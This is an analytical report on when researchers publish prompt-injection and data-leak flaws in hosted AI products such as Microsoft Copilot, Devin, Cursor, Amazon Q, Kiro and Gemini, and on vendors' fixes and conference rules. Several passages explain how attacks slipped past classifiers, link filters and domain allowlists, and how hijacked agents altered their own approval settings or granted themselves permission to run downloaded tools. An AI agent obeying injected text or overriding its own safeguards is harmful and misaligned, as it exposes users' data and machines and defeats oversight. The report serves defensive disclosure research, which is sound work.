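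A more serious objection is that many of the records are of little use even to customers who read them. Microsoft describes the January flaw in one sentence, as a faulty input check that let an unauthorised attacker disclose information over a network. The record lists the flaw as unexploited but has only a dash where the affected version should appear. A company could not tell from this which of its data had been at risk or for how long.

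Google has published a more specific record. The database vuln.today describes a critical flaw in Vertex AI Search for Commerce, a hosted product, that affected versions before 27 April 2026. An attacker who knew another customer's project number could guess the names of storage areas and read or alter the files in them. Knowing the date and the type of file, a customer can work out what was exposed and check whether anything changed. The CVE rules allow dates in place of version numbers, so Microsoft could also use them.

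| Flaw | How the public learned of it | Period of exposure given | Help with checking the past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot information leak, 2026 | Microsoft's CVE record | None | States that nobody exploited it |
| Vertex AI Search for Commerce, 2026 | Google's CVE record | Until 27 April 2026 | Names the files at risk |
| Looker Studio, 2025 | Google's bulletin, with no identifier | None | Names the features; no evidence of exploitation found |
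| Copilot audit log, 2025 | Korman's blog post | Until the fix of 17 August 2025 | Describes the request that left no entry |
| Copilot Studio logs, 2025 and 2026 | Datadog's blog post | At least 29 August to 25 September 2025, with later gaps | Gives searches of other logs |

Publishing after a complete server-side fix is also less risky than publishing after a fix to installed software, because nobody is still running the old version. The exception is a fix that stops only one instance of an attack, such as a block on one wording of a prompt injection, because the details could help someone write another. In that case the vendor can publish the dates, the type of data affected and any sign of exploitation, but leave out the prompt.

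Severity is a poor test of what customers need to be told, because a critical flaw that nobody exploited may leave them with nothing to do, while a less severe gap in a log can affect investigations for years. Not every such notice needs a CVE identifier. Microsoft prefers to notify customers directly, which would have worked in the audit-log case if the company could tell whose logs had gaps. If the missing entries made that impossible, it would have had to notify every Copilot customer to reach all the affected organisations.

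## When a flaw in a hosted AI product counts as fixed: Microsoft Copilot, 2025 and 2026

Datadog could check Microsoft's repair of the Copilot Studio logs by repeating a change and seeing whether it was logged. A researcher who has reported a prompt injection can also repeat the attack, but a failure is harder to interpret. The vendor may have closed the weakness, a filter may have recognised the old wording, or the attack may have failed by chance. With installed software, the finder can time publication to the release of a patch. Nobody outside the vendor can see when a fix is deployed to a hosted service, so the two sides need some other event to time publication.

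At least five events could mark a flaw in a hosted AI product as fixed: the reported input stops working, its variants stop working too, the vendor blocks the route by which stolen data leaves the product, the vendor changes the design so that a stranger's text can no longer direct the assistant, or the vendor says it has fixed the flaw. Between January 2025 and August 2026, researchers reported and published four attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistants. The right publication dates depend heavily on which event counts as the fix.

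### Four attacks on two products

Two of the attacks targeted Microsoft 365 Copilot, the enterprise product, which can read an employee's email, files, calendar and chats. The other two targeted Copilot Personal, the free consumer version, which stores information about its users and can read accounts they connect, such as Gmail. A fix for one product may not apply to the other.

The startup Aim Security found EchoLeak in the enterprise product in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. The attacker only had to send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, it could retrieve the email along with internal documents and follow the instructions. These were to leak the most sensitive information it had through the web address of an image, as in Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT. Aim made retrieval more likely by writing one long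 email with sections on many ordinary office topics.

Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, explains how Aim got past Microsoft's safeguards against each step. A classifier looked for injected instructions but missed an email that never mentioned AI and seemed to address its human reader. A filter removed outside links but missed those written in a less common format. The browser loaded images only from approved domains, but one of these hosted a Microsoft Teams service that fetched any address it received.

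In *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, Goldman (2025) reports that Microsoft first tried to fix EchoLeak in April and found further problems in May. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, date the full server-side fix to May. Aim waited for the fix and published on 11 June, the day Microsoft issued its advisory. Adir Gruss, Aim's chief technology officer, told Goldman that five months was "on the (very) high side" and that the fix took that long partly because Microsoft had to find the right teams and explain a new kind of flaw to them.

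The data-security company Varonis found the other three attacks. It reported Reprompt, which affected only the consumer product, on 31 August 2025, according to BeyondMachines' *Reprompt*. The victim clicked a link to Copilot's real website, and the link carried a prompt that Copilot ran as if the victim had typed it. The prompt told Copilot to write personal data into a web address on the attacker's server and then fetch that address. As Varonis' *Reprompt* (2026) explains, Copilot removed the data from the first request but not from a repeat, so the attacker's prompt told it to do everything twice. The server could then reply with further instructions.

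Microsoft had patched Reprompt by 13 January 2026, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot vulnerability allowed attackers to quietly steal your personal data* (2026). Varonis published its findings on 14 January. Varonis researcher Taler blamed the safeguard's design and said Microsoft had not thought through how someone could exploit the gap, according to *A single click mounted a covert, multistage attack against Copilot*, aggregoctt's copy of an Ars Technica report.

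SearchLeak brought the same kind of link to the enterprise product's search page. Varonis had expected the extra enterprise safeguards to stop it, according to its *SearchLeak* (2026). The prompt in the link instructed Copilot to find an email and write its title into the address of an image. Microsoft made such images harmless once an answer was complete, but the browser displayed the answer as it arrived and requested the image before then. The image's address pointed to Bing, an approved domain, and Bing's image search fetched the attacker's address. Microsoft published its advisory on 4 June 2026, and Varonis published its findings on 15 June. Neither gives the date when Varonis reported the flaw to Microsoft.

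Varonis reported CoSnitch, another attack on the consumer product, in December 2025. Its researchers had asked Copilot why a link could not run a prompt without the user pressing Enter. In its answer, Copilot described an undocumented setting that it said Microsoft had disabled. The researchers put the setting in a link and the prompt ran. The prompt could search the victim's connected accounts and send out the results by fetching a web address, as in Reprompt. Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026) dates the patch to 18 August 2026, the same day Varonis published the report.

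| Attack | Product | Reported | Fixed | Details public | How the prompt got in | How the data got out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Enterprise | January 2025 | May 2025 | 11 June 2025 | Email | Image request through Teams |
| Reprompt | Consumer | 31 August 2025 | By 13 January 2026 | 14 January 2026 | Link | Copilot's own web request |
| SearchLeak | Enterprise | No date given | By 4 June 2026 | 15 June 2026 | Link | Image request through Bing |
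| CoSnitch | Consumer | December 2025 | 18 August 2026 | 18 August 2026 | Link with an undocumented setting | Copilot's own web request |

In the three cases with known report dates, the embargo lasted well over 90 days, although no customer had to install anything. It lasted 131 to 161 days for EchoLeak, 136 for Reprompt and 230 to 260 for CoSnitch. A strict 90-day deadline for EchoLeak would have expired between 1 April and 1 May 2025, before Microsoft had finished the fix.

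It is harder to establish which step each fix blocked. Reddy and Gujral mention reports that, in response to EchoLeak, Microsoft began removing the unusual links and embedded images from incoming outside content and added options to stop Copilot from using outside messages in some situations. Public accounts of Reprompt say only that the attack stopped working, and Microsoft's advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch don't describe the change. TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions* speculates that Microsoft told Copilot not to explain its safeguards. Such an instruction would make the next flaw harder to find but would not stop a malicious link from working.

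### Which event should release the finder

If Microsoft's April 2025 fix stopped the exact email that Aim had reported, a rule that counts a flaw as fixed once the reported input no longer works would have let Aim publish a month too early. The rule would also give the vendor a reason to block only that email.

It is safer to count a flaw as fixed only when variants of the attack also fail, but this can delay publication by months. CoSnitch and Reprompt affected the same product, and both began with a link that ran a prompt and ended with a web request that sent the data out. Varonis reported CoSnitch in December, so it wasn't a way around the January fix, and Microsoft already knew about a similar attack when it confirmed that Reprompt was fixed. If Varonis had treated CoSnitch as a variant, it would have kept Reprompt secret until 18 August 2026, which is 352 days instead of 136.

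Varonis published Reprompt in January, when at least part of CoSnitch apparently still worked. Fame Systems, a German website, reports that Microsoft quietly made a partial fix in February, and *Microsoft patches a Copilot flaw that let one click steal your data* (Kantra, 2026) calls the August patch the final one. The January post did not reveal the undocumented setting, but it showed attackers that links and web requests were good places to look. It also gave users a reason to be careful with such links during the seven months before the final patch. Varonis saw no evidence that anyone had exploited CoSnitch.

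The longer embargo on CoSnitch may not have kept the flaw secret from everyone else. Microsoft credits three people with finding it: one at Varonis, one at Microsoft and one with no listed employer. Their different affiliations suggest they worked independently, but Microsoft does not say whether they did or when each found the flaw.

A better test is whether the vendor has blocked the route by which data leaves, because an attacker needs a way to get data out however the prompt is worded. Willison (2025) called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. Willison argues that the pattern recurs wherever a system combines private data, text from an attacker and a way to send data out.

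But the vendor and finder must define the route broadly enough. Closing the Teams service would have stopped EchoLeak's final step but left other approved domains that attackers could use in the same way. Aim had already found one in SharePoint, although that one required the victim to accept an invitation. Ravia's published list of approved domains also included Bing, which Varonis used for SearchLeak a year later. Publishing the list gave attackers little help, because Copilot's website sends it to every visitor's browser. Microsoft had a year to check whether any other domain on the list would fetch a URL supplied by an outsider.

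In the consumer product, data leaked through Copilot's web-reading feature, which many users want to keep. Microsoft could restrict the addresses Copilot may fetch, much as OpenAI did for ChatGPT's links and images. But even a complete block on outgoing data would not have fixed all of CoSnitch. If a user asked Copilot to summarise a malicious page, hidden text on the page could add the attacker's instructions to Copilot's permanent memory. Those instructions could then bias later answers without sending anything to the attacker.

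A design change could also address this, but a vendor may not be able to deliver one by any set date. Gruss told Goldman that fixing the underlying problem would take either added controls or a clearer separation of instructions from data. Aim published without waiting for such a fix. It hoped that other vendors with similar flaws would take notice, which they could not do while EchoLeak was secret.

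A redesign aimed at EchoLeak might also have missed SearchLeak. Ravia argues that an email from outside a company should not be able to direct Copilot to the company's internal data. In SearchLeak, a link put the attacker's instructions in the search box, which is meant for the employee's own requests. A system that tracked the origin of every email would still have treated those instructions as trusted unless it also treated text from links as untrusted, as Varonis recommends. "The design has changed" is therefore too vague a condition for publication.

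In all four cases, Aim and Varonis waited for Microsoft to say the flaw was fixed before they published. This gives both sides a clear date, and Microsoft can see parts of the service that outsiders cannot. But it lets the vendor decide how long the embargo lasts, and outsiders can learn very little from what Microsoft then publishes. In its advisories for SearchLeak and CoSnitch, Microsoft wrote that the flaw "has already been fully mitigated by Microsoft". exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the EchoLeak advisory, has the same sentence.

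Microsoft's record for CVE-2026-24299, another leak in the enterprise product, appeared in March 2026 with exactly the same one-sentence description that SearchLeak received in June. Readers can't tell from the descriptions whether Microsoft repaired one component twice or two unrelated ones.

"Fully mitigated" may also mean only that future attacks are blocked. Varonis found that instructions in Copilot's memory survived a password change and remained until the user deleted them. Instructions that an attacker had added before August could therefore still have been there after the patch, unless Microsoft removed them. Microsoft told users they didn't need to do anything, but checking their saved memories would have been a sensible precaution.

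The vendor's assurance that a flaw is fixed would be much more useful if it named the step that had changed. Microsoft could tell a finder, for example, that Bing will no longer fetch outside addresses for images in Copilot's answers. The finder could test that with a harmless address, without having to manipulate the model. Telling the finder privately would also avoid giving attackers a guide to the new defence. Such a notice seems the best release event for data-theft flaws, provided the finder also checks the other known routes and a deadline still applies if the vendor never names a change.

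### A conventional chain at OpenAI

Hosting alone does not make a repair hard to recognise. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how three researchers at the security company Hacktron used a series of conventional flaws to take over OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts on 25 July 2026. They began with OpenAI's public help forum, which ran on Discourse software. A specially made image exploited a memory bug in the library that decoded uploaded pictures, giving them control of the forum.

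From there, a flaw in OpenAI's login system let them into the accounts of employees who signed in to the forum. One employee had connected Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to the company's internal code. The researchers proved they had access by using it to propose a harmless change, then stopped testing.

OpenAI confirmed its fix about 14 hours after the first report. Discourse had its own fix ready by 27 July. That day it also began isolating image processing from the rest of the system, and on 28 July it published an advisory. OpenAI marked the report resolved on 1 September and paid $6,500. The researchers published on 13 September, 50 days after the break-in.

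Much of that wait was useful because other organisations run Discourse on their own servers. They had to rebuild their installations, as an ordinary update through the web interface might have left the old image library in place. Administrators had 47 days between the advisory and the detailed account, compared with the 30 days Project Zero allows after a patch. They could also check which version of the library they had.

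The chain also shows how a silent fix can leave other software vulnerable. The library's developers had changed the faulty code a year earlier without documenting the change as a security fix, and the version in Discourse's package still lacked it.

OpenAI's login flaw was more like the Copilot flaws, since only OpenAI could change the system. But someone with permission to test it could learn a good deal from one attempt, because a login server either accepts a forged identity or rejects it, however the request is worded. Copilot's repairs are hard to verify mainly because the attack passes through a language model, whose response can change from one attempt to the next.

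### What a failed retest proves

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time. If an attack works with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails *n* times in a row is

chance of *n* failures = (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose a vendor's fix reduces an attack's success rate to 5 percent. A finder who then tries the attack 20 times has about a 36 percent chance (0.95²⁰) of seeing it fail every time and wrongly concluding that it no longer works.

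| Remaining success rate | Chance that 20 attempts all fail | Attempts needed to bring that chance below 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.08% | 9 |
| 10% | 12% | 29 |
| 5% | 36% | 59 |
| 1% | 82% | 299 |

Twenty failed attempts are still some evidence that the fix is complete. If a researcher initially thought it equally likely that the fix was complete or that the attack still worked 5 percent of the time, the twenty failures would lower the probability of an incomplete fix from 50 to about 26 percent. The remaining risk matters because an email that worked 5 percent of the time would succeed about 50 times if 1,000 people's assistants processed it.

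The calculation also assumes that the finder is repeating the right attack. The safeguard in the Reprompt case checked the first web request but not the second, so a finder who tested only single requests could have failed a thousand times without finding the flaw. The finder should therefore vary the attack as well as repeat it, especially at the step the vendor says it changed. For EchoLeak, the finder would include the ways of writing a link that Ravia lists, all of which got past Microsoft's original filter.

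A vendor can replace the model or adjust a filter without telling anyone, so attempts made a few days apart may not test the same product. A fix can also stop working, as Microsoft's logging fix did. A finder can record the date of each attempt and test again just before publication, but cannot repeat an old test on the old system.

A prompt injection test can appear to succeed when the model has only invented a convincing private record. To rule this out, a researcher can put a long random string in a test account and watch for it on the receiving server, since the model is extremely unlikely to invent the same string. Varonis did something similar with Reprompt, using a made-up secret phrase that Copilot removed from the first request and sent in the second.

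This method is little help when someone unexpectedly sees what looks like a stranger's data. *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) is one researcher's account of such a case. Adam Uzonyi says that during ordinary use, ChatGPT produced medical information that seemed to belong to another user. Uzonyi reported it through OpenAI's bug bounty, where a reviewer closed the report as "Not reproducible" and asked for proof of impact. After further reports, OpenAI reopened the case, gave it the highest priority and paid $2,000. It said an internal review had confirmed an underlying technical issue that "occurred only in narrow conditions".

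The account is inconsistent about whether the data was real. Uzonyi writes in the abstract that OpenAI later confirmed that it belonged to another user, but further on writes that OpenAI did not confirm this. The reward shows that OpenAI found a real flaw, but not that the medical record was genuine. Uzonyi could not check this without comparing the text with OpenAI's records.

Uzonyi recommends that vendors make this comparison before they close any report of leaked personal data. The proposal is sound, because repeating the prompt does not show whether the data is real. A leak that depends on rare conditions inside the service may not recur in hundreds of attempts, and an invented record might come back in a similar form every time.

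The same limits apply after the fix, when the finder cannot reliably trigger the leak to check whether it is gone. OpenAI marked Uzonyi's report resolved, but when he asked about publication, the company said it was still analyzing the fix. In the meantime, it allowed him to say only that he had submitted a report and received an award. Bugcrowd has since listed the report as disclosed, although the text there still says OpenAI has not approved its publication.

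## Conference talks, paper deadlines and the Month of AI Bugs, August 2025

Researchers usually have to agree on a publication date with the vendor, but conference organisers set the date of a talk without consulting the vendor. They accept talks months ahead and announce the titles and abstracts. If the vendor's fix isn't ready, the speaker can go ahead, leave parts out or cancel, but can't postpone the talk by two days, as Microsoft asked Google to do with a disclosure in January 2015. The announcement itself may also help attackers, who can learn where to look from an abstract about taking over a particular assistant.

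Black Hat and DEF CON, two large security conferences, take place in Las Vegas in early August, so many of these dates fall close together. In August 2025 Johann Rehberger also published reports on AI products on his own schedule, with a new one almost every day.

### The Month of AI Bugs

The campaign had the same format as the Month of Browser Bugs of 2006. According to its website, Embrace The Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), Rehberger wanted to raise awareness of weaknesses in AI agents and hold unresponsive vendors to account. Most of the targets were coding agents, which write and run software for a developer. The list in Embrace The Red's *Wrap Up* has 29 posts and names 15 products, including ChatGPT, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and Amazon's Kiro. The last post demonstrated AgentHopper, a research project showing how such flaws could have been combined to spread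 an AI virus.

A typical attack began when a developer asked an agent to look at a file or bug report containing planted instructions. Twelve of the posts were published between about one and ten months after the flaws they described were reported.

| Product | Posts | Reported | Vendor's response before the post | Days from report to post |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 1 | October 2024 | No reply to recent enquiries | 274 to 304 |
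| Codex | 2 | 10 June 2025 | Closed as "Not Applicable" the same day | 53 |
| Cursor | 4 | 30 June 2025 | Fix released on 29 July | 35 |
| Amp | 5 | Early July 2025 | Fixed within days | About 30 |
| Devin | 6, 7 and 8 | 6 April 2025 | Acknowledged, then no replies | 122 to 124 |
| Amp | 16 and 17 | 14 June 2025 | Fixed quickly | 63 and 64 |
| Amazon Q Developer | 19 and 20 | 4 and 5 July 2025 | Approval step added on 17 July | 46 |
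| Kiro | 26 | 15 July 2025 | Fixed by 5 August | 42 |

Vendors' notices show that two more posts came after a fix. GitLab's *CVE-2025-53110* (2025) lists a 1 July fix for Anthropic's filesystem server, a connector that gives AI products access to files. Amazon fixed a second leak in Amazon Q on 29 July. Of these 14 posts, nine covered flaws that the vendor had at least partly fixed, one covered a flaw that OpenAI had rejected, and four covered flaws about which OpenAI or Cognition, the maker of Devin, had stopped replying.

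None of the 14 posts broke the usual rules on timing. When Rehberger published less than 90 days after reporting a bug, the vendor had already released a fix or closed the report. Project Zero also publishes when a vendor refuses to fix a bug. When vendors ignored his reports, Rehberger waited at least 122 days before publishing.

The posts on Claude Code and GitHub Copilot carried CVE identifiers, and Microsoft had fixed the Copilot flaw by 19 August. Another 13 posts covered OpenHands, Jules, Windsurf, Manus, Cline, research agents in general and AgentHopper. Including them would probably raise the share of unfixed flaws. Halfway through the month, Willison (2025) wrote in *The Summer of Johann* that an "alarming number" of flaws remained unfixed after 90 or 120 days. The Devin reports account for the 120-day cases, but no report in the table was about 90 days old by then, so the 90-day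 cases were probably among the posts on OpenHands and Jules.

### Fixes before the posts, and one belated bulletin

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, could draw diagrams from a text format called Mermaid, and a diagram could include an image from any website. Injected text could therefore leak a secret through the image's address, as in the ChatGPT leak of 2023. According to Embrace The Red's *Cursor IDE*, the company resolved the flaw in a week but shipped the fix three weeks later, with its next major release. Rehberger published six days after that release, so users had much less time to install the fix than the 30 days Project Zero allows.

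The fix may also have been incomplete. In October, Cursor's Mermaid feature received a second CVE identifier for leaking data through images. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-61589* (2025) lists versions up to 1.6 as affected, although Cursor had released its first fix in version 1.3.

Amazon fixed its worst flaw faster but told customers much later. Amazon Q asked for the developer's approval before running risky commands, but not before running those it classed as read-only. It put "find" in the read-only class, although "find" can start another program for each file it locates. A comment hidden in source code could therefore make Amazon Q run anything an attacker chose. Amazon took 13 days after Rehberger's report to move "find" into a class that needs approval.

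Amazon then asked Rehberger to withhold the details for about four weeks so it could assign a CVE identifier and coordinate the announcement, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer*. The day before the post, Amazon decided not to assign one because the attack "first requires system compromise". Rehberger didn't understand what this meant. The reason seems to conflict with the attack, which only required the developer to open someone else's project and ask the agent to explain a file.

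AWS published a bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), on 7 October, seven weeks after the post and 82 days after the fix. The bulletin responds to the Month of AI Bugs by name, lists the affected versions and advises customers to upgrade. It describes the Amazon Q attack as requiring an open chat session and a malicious file, without mentioning a need for an already compromised system. Rehberger's posts seem to have led Amazon to notify customers, which the private report had not done.

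The bulletin also shows how loosely people use the word "fixed". Kiro could rewrite its own settings file, so injected text could make it add any command to the list of those that ran without approval. Amazon's update made Kiro ask before changing the file, but only in Supervised mode. In Autopilot mode, which the bulletin also lists as affected, the agent could apparently still change its settings without asking. The bulletin names version 0.1.42 both as the release that fixed the problem and as an affected version, which leaves it unclear whether users of that version needed to upgrade.

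Sourcegraph dealt quickly with three flaws in its coding agent Amp. One came partly from the models Amp used. Unicode includes "tag" characters that don't show on a screen but many models read as text, so an attacker could hide instructions in a harmless-looking page. Rehberger had told all the major model vendors about this, most of them more than 16 months earlier. According to Embrace The Red's *Amp Code*, only OpenAI seemed to have dealt with it in the model or its interface. Sourcegraph apparently removed the characters before they reached the model, which fully fixed the flaw in Amp, but every other product using those models still needed its own fix.

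OpenHands offered users guidance rather than a patch. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenHands and the Lethal Trifecta*, it displayed images in its chat and so had the same kind of leak as Cursor. Rehberger wrote about the leak on 9 and 10 August. On 14 August the company published Brennan's (2025) *Mitigating Prompt Injection Attacks in Software Agents*, which warned that an agent with a web-fetching tool can both receive malicious instructions and send data out. The timing suggests that this was a reply to Rehberger.

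### Reports that vendors rejected or ignored

OpenAI may have had a reasonable case for rejecting the Codex report. Codex runs on OpenAI's servers, and its internet access is off by default. Users who turn it on can restrict it to a list of 71 domains that programmers commonly need. Rehberger noticed that the list included azure.com, and anyone can rent a server from Microsoft with an azure.com address. A malicious bug report could then make Codex download and run a program from that server. OpenAI's documentation already warned about the risks of internet access, so OpenAI could say that users had accepted them. But a user who chose the restricted list would reasonably have expected it to block a stranger's server. OpenAI had also invited feedback on the list, and according to Embrace The Red's *Turning ChatGPT Codex Into A ZombAI Agent*, it had not acted on Rehberger's feedback by the time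 of the post.

Devin, which Cognition sells as a software engineer that can work unsupervised, was more exposed. Rehberger paid $500 for a month's access. *I Spent $500 To Test Devin AI For Prompt Injection*, published on Embrace The Red, describes how a bug report sent Devin to a website that offered a "support tool". Devin downloaded the tool, found that it lacked permission to run it, granted itself permission and ran it, which gave the attacker control of the machine. Cognition acknowledged Rehberger's report within days but never answered questions about a fix or a publication date.

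Willison thought that vendors had mostly left flaws open where closing them would make the product much less useful. That fits part of the Devin case. Rehberger recommended blocking outgoing connections by default and making a person approve sensitive actions outside the chat, and both would slow down an agent that people buy to work alone. But it doesn't explain Devin's data leak through images from untrusted sites, described in Embrace The Red's *How Devin AI Can Leak Your Secrets via Multiple Means*, because Sourcegraph had closed the same leak in Amp and Amp remained useful. Cognition had also apparently switched off link previews in Slack, which closed a similar leak there.

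Devin's users couldn't fix the service themselves, but publication let them follow Rehberger's advice to keep passwords and private networks away from it. For ChatGPT, where users had fewer options, he described the leak but withheld the exact prompt, which he planned to publish only after OpenAI fixed the flaw.

Some reports may have started late because vendors were hard to reach. Rehberger found an email address for Amazon Q on the project's GitHub page, and after some correspondence Amazon sent him to a form on HackerOne, according to Embrace The Red's *Amazon Q Developer for VS Code Vulnerable to Invisible Prompt Injection*. A delay of a week or two matters much more when publication is set for a date in August than when the embargo is open-ended.

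### AgentFlayer and the Gemini invitations

On 6 August, the day of the first Devin post, Michael Bargury and Tamir Ishay Sharbat of Zenity presented a set of attacks called AgentFlayer at Black Hat. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* lists the targets as ChatGPT, Copilot Studio, Cursor, Salesforce Einstein, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot. Some attacks required the victim to click something, while others required no action. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes how an attacker who knew only a ChatGPT user's email address could take over the user's sessions, reach connected files in Google Drive and alter ChatGPT's memory.

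Bargury opened with the last slide of his talk from the year before, on hacking Microsoft Copilot, and asked whether anything was better. "Well, they've changed — but they're not better," he answered, according to a press report that mbgsec (2025) reproduces. A single bug report can't answer that question, and his talk couldn't really settle it either, because speakers show the attacks that worked. On stage, an assistant that now resists nine attacks in ten would look just as bad as one that resists none.

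Bargury concedes in his newsletter, *Pwn the Enterprise*, that users can do nothing tangible against a zero-click attack. Publishing before a fix therefore doesn't help them protect themselves, which is one of the usual reasons for doing it. Administrators can still disconnect an assistant from their company's files, and the talk also promised to cover mitigations that work, which would help people who build or configure agents. But a talk about an unfixed zero-click attack benefits someone using ChatGPT at home almost entirely by putting pressure on OpenAI.

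The researchers who attacked Google's Gemini that summer gave the company a conventional embargo. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) showed that an attacker could plant a prompt in the subject of a calendar invitation or an email and have Gemini follow it. Google asked for 90 days to "identify, develop, and deploy mitigations". Google said it tested the mitigations extensively and deployed them to all users before the details were published.

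Google and the researchers still disagreed about how practical the attacks were. Google called them "theoretical" in its statement, while the paper's subtitle describes them as "practical and dangerous", and the researchers stress in the text that simple prompts were enough. They tested only in a controlled environment and harmed no outsiders, but they attacked the product that people were using, so "theoretical" seems the wrong word. Google's word "mitigations" is more careful, since it implies that the attacks became harder, not that Gemini had completely stopped obeying instructions in invitations.

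Nassi and colleagues hoped for a "wake-up call" like the 2015 remote attack on a Jeep Cherokee, which changed how people saw car security. That goal was compatible with giving Google its 90 days. A fixed event date causes little trouble if the vendor learns of the flaw a full embargo period in advance and can finish a useful mitigation in that time.

### What USENIX Security asks of authors

Academic papers have fixed dates too, but review usually leaves the vendor more time. USENIX Security, a leading academic security conference, accepts papers on prompt injection, jailbreaks and model stealing if they matter to the security of wider systems. For its meeting of 12 to 14 August 2026, USENIX's *Announcement and Call for Papers* (2026) expects researchers to tell the responsible party about a vulnerability as soon as they discover it. Authors who want to delay must show why this is better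 for users. The conference may reject a paper if they submit it without telling the vendor or justifying the delay.

USENIX favours prompt disclosure because attackers may find the flaw independently and vendors may need a long time to mitigate it. For flaws that affect many organisations, it suggests disclosing through a coordinator such as CISA. Authors must also state whom they told and what the outcome was.

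The call for papers sets no waiting period between the report to the vendor and publication, and it doesn't require a fix before a paper appears. This suits prompt injection better than a rule that waits for a patch, because authors can write that the vendor reduced the problem or refused to act. In practice, the review schedule delays publication.

| Step | First cycle | Second cycle |
|---|---|---|
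| Submission deadline | 26 August 2025 | 5 February 2026 |
| Decision | 4 December 2025 | 14 May 2026 |
| Final paper due | 15 January 2026 | 11 June 2026 |
| Normal publication | After 15 January 2026 | 12 August 2026 |
| Latest publication under an embargo | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026 |

An author who told the vendor only on the day of the submission deadline would still give it at least 142 days before publication in the first cycle and 188 in the second. First-cycle authors could ask USENIX to hold the paper until the conference, which would extend the vendor's time to 351 days. The conference releases all embargoed papers on its opening day, even if a vendor needs until September.

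These waits apply only if the researchers publish nothing earlier. USENIX lets them post a preprint, give talks or disclose the flaw publicly during review. Preprints have no set publication date, so researchers can choose their own, as Nasr and colleagues did when they gave OpenAI 90 days. They can also give the vendor too little notice, for example by telling it on Monday about a paper that goes up on Friday, and the conference could not intervene until it received the submission.

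Peer review complicates disclosure in two other ways. Reviewers must keep submissions confidential, but each one is another person who knows about the flaw during the embargo. Also, a paper rejected in the first cycle can't be submitted to the second, so a researcher who insists on conference publication may keep a flaw secret for months after the vendor has fixed it.

The organisers also ask authors to share their code and data at submission, which for an attack paper could mean working exploits. Authors may hold material back to prevent an attack from being used before defences are in place, as long as they explain this. According to the call, sometimes the most ethical course is not to publish, and its ethics section requires an analysis of everyone the work might affect. *A Guide to Stakeholder Analysis for Cybersecurity Researchers* (2025) presents this requirement as part of a wider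 trend among academic venues. In July 2026 USENIX issued its call for 2027, which again allows the organisers to reject papers on ethical grounds.

### Whether fixed dates help

The best argument for a fixed date is that it makes vendors act, but the Month of AI Bugs offers only weak evidence of this. Sourcegraph, Cursor and Amazon fixed their bugs within days or weeks of hearing from Rehberger. They might have worked just as fast without a fixed date, because the fixes were fairly easy and someone was reading the reports. Cognition had four months and stayed silent. The clearest effect came after publication, when Amazon issued the bulletin.

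A stronger argument is that a batch of reports shows which mistakes recur. Amp, GitHub Copilot and Kiro could edit the settings that were meant to restrain them. Claude Code and Amazon Q ran network look-ups without asking for approval, and an attacker could put stolen data in the name being looked up. Willison listed such patterns from the first 15 posts alone, and any company building an agent could quickly check its own product against them.

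Researchers can, however, publish a type of flaw without setting a date or even naming a product. *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, from the security company Trail of Bits in October 2025, described three popular agents that ran approved commands with dangerous options, the same kind of mistake Amazon made with "find". Disclosure to the vendors was still under way, so the company published the technique without naming the agents. Builders could learn from this at once, but users of the three agents could not tell that they were at risk, and the vendors escaped the embarrassment that Rehberger had wanted vendors to face. It is hard to know how often speakers change or drop a talk to accommodate a vendor, because a talk withdrawn before the programme comes out leaves no public trace.

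Holding reports back to publish them in a single month can also delay other vendors in learning about flaws. Rehberger reported two of the Amp flaws on 14 June, and Sourcegraph fixed them quickly, but the posts came out in mid-August. Other vendors with the same image leak could have used the details in June. Kiro went on sale in mid-July with the settings flaw that Rehberger had found in Amp earlier that month. An immediate post probably wouldn't have helped AWS, which would have had only days to act on it, but a longer wait could easily let another product ship with a known flaw.

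Researchers also used showmanship to present their findings. Rehberger's demonstrations opened a calculator on the victim's machine, the usual proof that an attacker can run any program, and his posts called hijacked agents "ZombAIs". Zenity (2025) announced the "silent hijacking" of major companies' agents. These are fair descriptions of what the attacks could do, and dull reports get ignored. But conference talks favour complete takeovers over problems that are harder to demonstrate, such as the missing log entries in Copilot, which could mislead an investigation years later. Piao and colleagues compared vendors' policies with 260 academic articles and 320 real incidents, and found that vendors and researchers both concentrate on technical vulnerabilities, although most of the incidents concerned harmful content.

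## Publication after silence or a refusal to fix, 2025 and 2026

Piao and colleagues drew their 264 AI vendors from product lists published by the research firm Gartner. They looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on the main bug bounty platforms and through web searches. For 96 companies (36 percent), they found no disclosure channel, meaning neither a policy nor a contact for reports. The other 168 had at least one of these, though 21 offered only an email address or a similar contact.

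Only 48 vendors, 18 percent of the sample, mentioned AI flaws. When their policies described a flaw by its result, such as access to another customer's data, they accepted it 91 percent of the time. Acceptance varied more for named attacks, and those percentages are based on very few policies. Ten policies accepted prompt injection and four excluded it, an acceptance rate of 71 percent. Three accepted jailbreaks and eight excluded them, a rate of 27 percent that would rise to 45 percent if two of the eight changed to accepting them. One policy in seven accepted hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact.

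Only two vendors said they excluded a flaw because patching it was impossible. More often, vendors wanted evidence of a real security impact (eight), regarded the behaviour as normal for a model (seven), wanted a reproducible attack (five), or considered the risk low (four). Most exclusions therefore rest on claims about how much a flaw matters or who is responsible for it, which a researcher can dispute.

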